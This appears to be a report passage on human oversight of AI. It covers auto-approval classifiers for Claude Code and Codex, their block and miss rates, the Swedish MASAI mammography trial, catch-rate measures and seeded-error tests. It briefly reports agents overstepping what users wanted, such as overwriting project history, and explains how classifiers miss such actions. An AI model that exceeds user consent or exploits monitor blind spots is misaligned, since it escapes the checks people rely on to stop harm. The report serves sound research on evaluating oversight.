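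The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking. If that judgment flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick judgment flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the final decision blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, the share the classifier missed rose from 6.6% after the quick judgment to 17% after the final decision. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the final decision could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

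If 5 of an agent's 1,000 commands were dangerous, a classifier with these rates would block about eight commands, half of them justifiably, and let about one dangerous command through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

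Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can run commands and edit certain files freely. A second agent reviews requests to do anything outside it. In an example based on OpenAI's own use, 10,000 actions go through as follows:

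| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. The reviewing agent approved 99% of the requests it saw, while Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most requests may be harmless. In artificial cases where Codex overstepped its instructions, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of the actions.

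People still set the goals and the rules, answer when the agent gets stuck, and inspect the finished work. Claude Code brings the user back after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts its work after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can let Codex retry a denied action once, though the reviewing agent may deny it again. Requests to control other apps on the user's computer still go straight to the user.

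The few requests that reach a person are much more likely to need a decision than ordinary permission prompts, so people should find them easier to take seriously. But if the classifier wrongly approves an action, it never reaches a person for review. OpenAI says its reviewing agent checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may also get worse at reviewing if they seldom do it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests keeping some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and maintain their skills.

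The best evidence on harm in real use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. A language model rated how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands manually may have been doing riskier work. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

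### How experienced users supervise agents

Even before auto mode became the default, people approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does between stops), compared with 5% for new users.

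Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work, and they step in when something goes wrong. That could be a better use of effort, because users no longer have to approve steps that are obviously fine. But the figures don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt.

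People seem to interrupt mostly to get the task done. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical information or corrected Claude, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% they had enough help to continue alone. A person who interrupts because the agent is slow is paying attention, but not necessarily to whether its next command is safe.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Stopping at a real choice, as with plans, lets users spend their effort on decisions that need their judgment, but Anthropic couldn't tell how many of the questions were necessary.

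In other companies' products built on Claude, people seem to be less involved in harder work. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If errors on complex tasks are more likely or do more damage, ranking actions by expected loss would direct more human review to those tasks, not less. But checking every step of a long task is impractical, and some companies may review the finished work in ways that Anthropic can't see.

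### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest test of using AI to direct experts' effort comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram from the national screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could select the mammograms that needed two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

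Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

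| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the AI-supported group needed 44% less reading. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. With AI support, radiologists also found more cancers without wrongly recalling a larger share of healthy women.

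*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Their rate is the closest measure of how many cancers screening misses, although some may have been too small to see at the time. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its aim but didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

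The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Finding more isn't always better, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The expert panel thinks most of the extra detections were useful, since they were mainly small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues likewise found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began.

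MASAI supports the fourth premise, with two qualifications. The AI both allocated the reading and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Also, a person read every mammogram, even those with low scores, whereas in Claude Code and Codex nobody sees most of the actions that the automatic checks allow. In a separate study of Norwegian mammograms, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A programme that had people read only the mammograms with the highest score would have missed many cancers that a single reader might catch.

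The MASAI trial also measured missed cancers. It assigned women at random and followed them for up to two years, during which many of the missed cancers came to light. Anthropic and OpenAI can count approvals, blocks and interruptions, but these counts only show how people and classifiers behaved, not how many harmful actions both missed. Some of those actions, such as an agent sending a password to the wrong server, may never be discovered.

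## Testing whether an interface improves oversight

A company that redesigns its review screen can seldom wait two years, as the MASAI trial did, to find out what its supervisors missed. It usually relies on quicker measures: how much supervisors like the screen, how confident they feel, how often they approve, and how often they are right overall. Each of these can rise while supervisors catch fewer errors.

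### Figures that mislead

People often prefer designs that take less effort, so a high satisfaction score may only mean that the screen is easy to click through. People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are also a weak guide to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their reliance on an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, so a lower rating could be a good sign.

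Confidence and approval rates are also unreliable measures of oversight. Most programmers who missed silent defects were confident in their code. A 97% approval rate can mean either that nearly all the commands are safe or that nobody reads them.

Overall accuracy mixes decisions about correct outputs with decisions about wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people either followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain came from following correct advice more often.

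The rarer an AI's errors are, the less a supervisor's average accuracy shows about how well they catch those errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. At these rates, if only 1% of suggestions were wrong, the two groups' overall accuracy would be 79.1% and 81.9%. Those averages alone would not show an evaluator that the very experienced group was right more than twice as often when the suggestion was wrong.

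### Measures that separate the cases

A better test reports the *catch rate* (the share of wrong items that supervisors reject) alongside the share of right items they reject by mistake. Suppose 10% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and a team tests three designs. Supervisors take 30 seconds per item with the original design and with one that adds warnings, and 60 seconds with one that adds evidence:

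| Design | Wrong items caught | Right items rejected | Right decisions overall | *d′* | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 10% | 85% | 1.03 | 4.8 |
| Warnings | 60% | 20% | 78% | 1.09 | 7.2 |
| Evidence | 60% | 10% | 87% | 1.53 | 3.6 |

A supervisor who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time, which is more than with any of these designs. Evidence helps people most on each item, but warnings catch the most errors per hour, so a supervisor with more work than time might do better with warnings. However, per 1,000 items, warnings catch 20 more errors than the original design but cause 90 more false rejections, so they improve on the original design only if missing an error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false rejection.

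The nearly equal *d′* values for the original design and the warnings suggest that warnings mainly made supervisors more willing to reject items, not better at telling right items from wrong ones. But *d′* assumes that wrong items vary as much as right ones in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested this assumption in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. They asked 31 airport security officers to inspect X-ray images under two instructions. One was to decide as usual, and the other was to be more willing to call a bag suspicious. The latter should not have changed the officers' ability to recognise weapons, but their *d′* fell.

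An alternative measure, *d*ₐ, allows the spread to differ:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the spread for harmless items divided by the spread for harmful ones. With *s* at 0.6, *d*ₐ stayed constant under both instructions. In a second experiment, with 124 officers, *s* was about 0.5. The spread may be larger for harmful items because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others, which is probably also true of AI errors.

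The choice of measure can change whether a design appears to improve judgement. Suppose the warnings only made supervisors more willing to reject items, so that they rejected 20% of correct items instead of 10%. The catch rate would rise from 40% to 57% if *d′* is the right model, but only to 49% if *d*ₐ with *s* at 0.5 is. The observed 60% is therefore almost no improvement in judgement under the first model and a substantial one under the second. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. A team can also ask supervisors how sure they are that each item is wrong, and use the ratings to estimate how the catch rate rises with the false rejection rate.

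When supervisors form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer, researchers can measure how the advice changes it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, describes a pair associated with a 2023 paper by Schemmer and co-authors:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
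- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A design can easily raise one score while lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the features behind an answer. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only one of these results would have been misleading.

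These scores require people to answer first. Answering first is a forcing function that reduces overreliance, so the test may make an interface look safer than it is in ordinary use. The scores also don't suit work such as reviewing a thousand lines of code, where the supervisor has no initial answer of their own. The verifiability score *v*<sub>bal</sub> separates cases in a similar way, using a judgement made without the AI's reasons.

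### The team against the AI alone

A supervisor may improve with an interface and still do worse than the AI would without supervision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

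One of the experiments shows both patterns, using the same design and an equally accurate AI for each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A company that compared only people with and without AI would report a 14-point gain on the hotel reviews, although the AI alone would have done better still. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed the combined results.

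The experiments varied widely, so their averages predict little about any particular system. The experiments also predate current models, which outperform people at many more tasks. This probably makes the losing pattern more common, at least where a person makes the final decision, as in over 95% of the systems studied.

However, the purpose of oversight is sometimes to prevent harm rather than improve overall performance. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with the AI to perform better than either could alone. A supervisor who wrongly rejects a few harmless commands but stops one that would wipe a database may lower the average score and still be worthwhile. The comparison with the AI alone should therefore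 measure harm as well as accuracy.

### Why rare errors are hard to test

A catch rate depends only on the wrong items, so a test that contains few of them reveals little. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With *h*₁ and *h*₂ for the catch rates of two designs, the number of errors each group of supervisors must judge is approximately:

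errors per group = 7.85 × [*h*₁(1 − *h*₁) + *h*₂(1 − *h*₂)] / (*h*₁ − *h*₂)²

Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 80 errors per group (7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04). If 1% of items are wrong, each group has to review about 8,000 items, which would take 133 hours at a minute each. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350 errors, or 35,000 items. The formula assumes independent decisions, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so a test with a few supervisors who each judge many items needs more errors than the formula gives.

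Studies of breast cancer screening also need large samples, because few of the women screened have cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, so each group in a study would need between 20,000 and 27,000 women to include 80 cancers.

Researchers also have to know which items were wrong. To count the misses among 16,000 items, someone would have to check all of them by a more reliable method.

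### Planting errors

Seeded errors remove the need for that second check, because researchers already know where the errors are. They can also make a test much shorter. If 5% of items contain a seeded error, 1,600 items are enough to include 80. But people become more watchful when errors are more common, so the catch rate in such a test will probably be higher than in normal work. Keeping seeded errors at 1% still takes 8,000 items, but supervisors can review those items as part of their ordinary workload.

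Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose supervisors catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, and 20 got through. If the planted errors are more obvious and supervisors catch 90% of them, the same calculation gives about 33 real errors, so the company would believe that only 3 got through instead of 20.

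Airports have long used this method. Many use *threat image projection*, software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' bags. The security officers who inspect the images see threats more often and get feedback, and the software measures how many they catch. Under European Union rules, an officer whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

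*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where officers caught 88% of projected threats on average. 51 of these officers rated 600 images of projected threats for realism. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would try to hide it. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into a bag or suitcase.

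Officers could therefore learn to look for signs of the software instead of signs of a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate probably overstates how well officers detect real threats. The rate may still be useful for comparing officers, since those who catch more projected threats also do better in a certification test. Somewhat inflated catch rates can also be used to compare two interfaces, as long as neither interface makes planted errors easier to recognise as fakes. For example, highlighting unusual wording could help supervisors spot a sentence that a researcher had inserted by hand, but not the AI's own fluent mistakes.

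Researchers have begun to plant errors in AI judgements as well. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored the videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points, and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

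The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. Their catch rate rose from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four, so a test with only large errors would have made them look much better. Preparing the errors also took care, and the team had to discard 8 of the original 34 as invalid.

The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, whether its score was correct (17% of cases) or a planted error (21%). This is not necessarily a failure, because experts who had already scored the video correctly had no reason to change their scores. A test should record separately whether people notice an error and whether they make the right final decision.

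When a test uses planted errors, the kinds of error matter as much as their size. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak did not measure how often the reviewers raised false alarms.

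### How much review a system needs

Catch rates describe the supervisor. An organisation choosing between AI systems may also want to know how much supervision each one would need. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure this as the share of cases that must go to a person for the whole process to reach a target reliability. With *k* for the share of cases accepted without review, *a* for the accuracy of those cases and *a*<sub>h</sub> for the share of reviewed cases that people get right:

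reliability = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *a*<sub>h</sub>

A team at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and its confidence, and answers below a confidence threshold went to review. The team chose each threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of the estimated range for its reliability was at least 76%.

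Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. That is 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases for the system with slightly higher accuracy. GPT-5.4 needed more review because its confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5.

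No clinician reviewed these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, which is optimistic given how often people accept wrong AI outputs in experiments. They also calculated that, with the current thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got at least 68% of the cases right, and GPT-5.4 would if they got at least 81% right. A company could use seeded errors to measure its own reviewers' success rate with each interface and put the result into the formula.

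Comparisons at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was better at identifying its errors. Yet meeting the target required reviewing 61.9% of cases with Qwen and only 33.9% with MiniMax. Qwen's available thresholds were too far apart, so the one that met the target sent far more cases to review than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

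### Three months of oversight work

Most of the interface experiments described so far lasted one or two sessions, which is too short to show whether supervisors get bored, find workarounds or stop using a feature. Practice can also remove a benefit, as it apparently did when Google DeepMind's raters no longer gained from seeing quotations.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course, where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching, the tutors had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

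At the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors found the reviewing repetitive and doubted that it achieved anything. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing conversations by features such as length
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with other tutors
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a button for saving conversations for later
- a way to send messages to students
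- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far

The filter and the sharing page helped most. Tutors liked choosing what to read, and said that sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. But in the questionnaire, all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that the sharing page made tutors more aware of how little contact the task involved. Someone who had seen only the questionnaire would probably have removed this page, even though it was one of the most popular features.

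The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show whether the changes improved oversight. The filter could even have made oversight worse, because tutors used it to find the most interesting conversations, and a dull conversation may contain just as many errors. The study also had no comparison group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features.

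Changing the screen could not solve two remaining problems. Tutors still couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference, and the course had used it to change the assistant only once. They also had no agreed standard for a good reply. One tutor objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show tutors where they disagree, but that the people responsible for the assistant have to decide how it should behave. Until they do, nobody can measure a catch rate for the disputed replies or plant errors among them, because the tutors would not agree on which were wrong.
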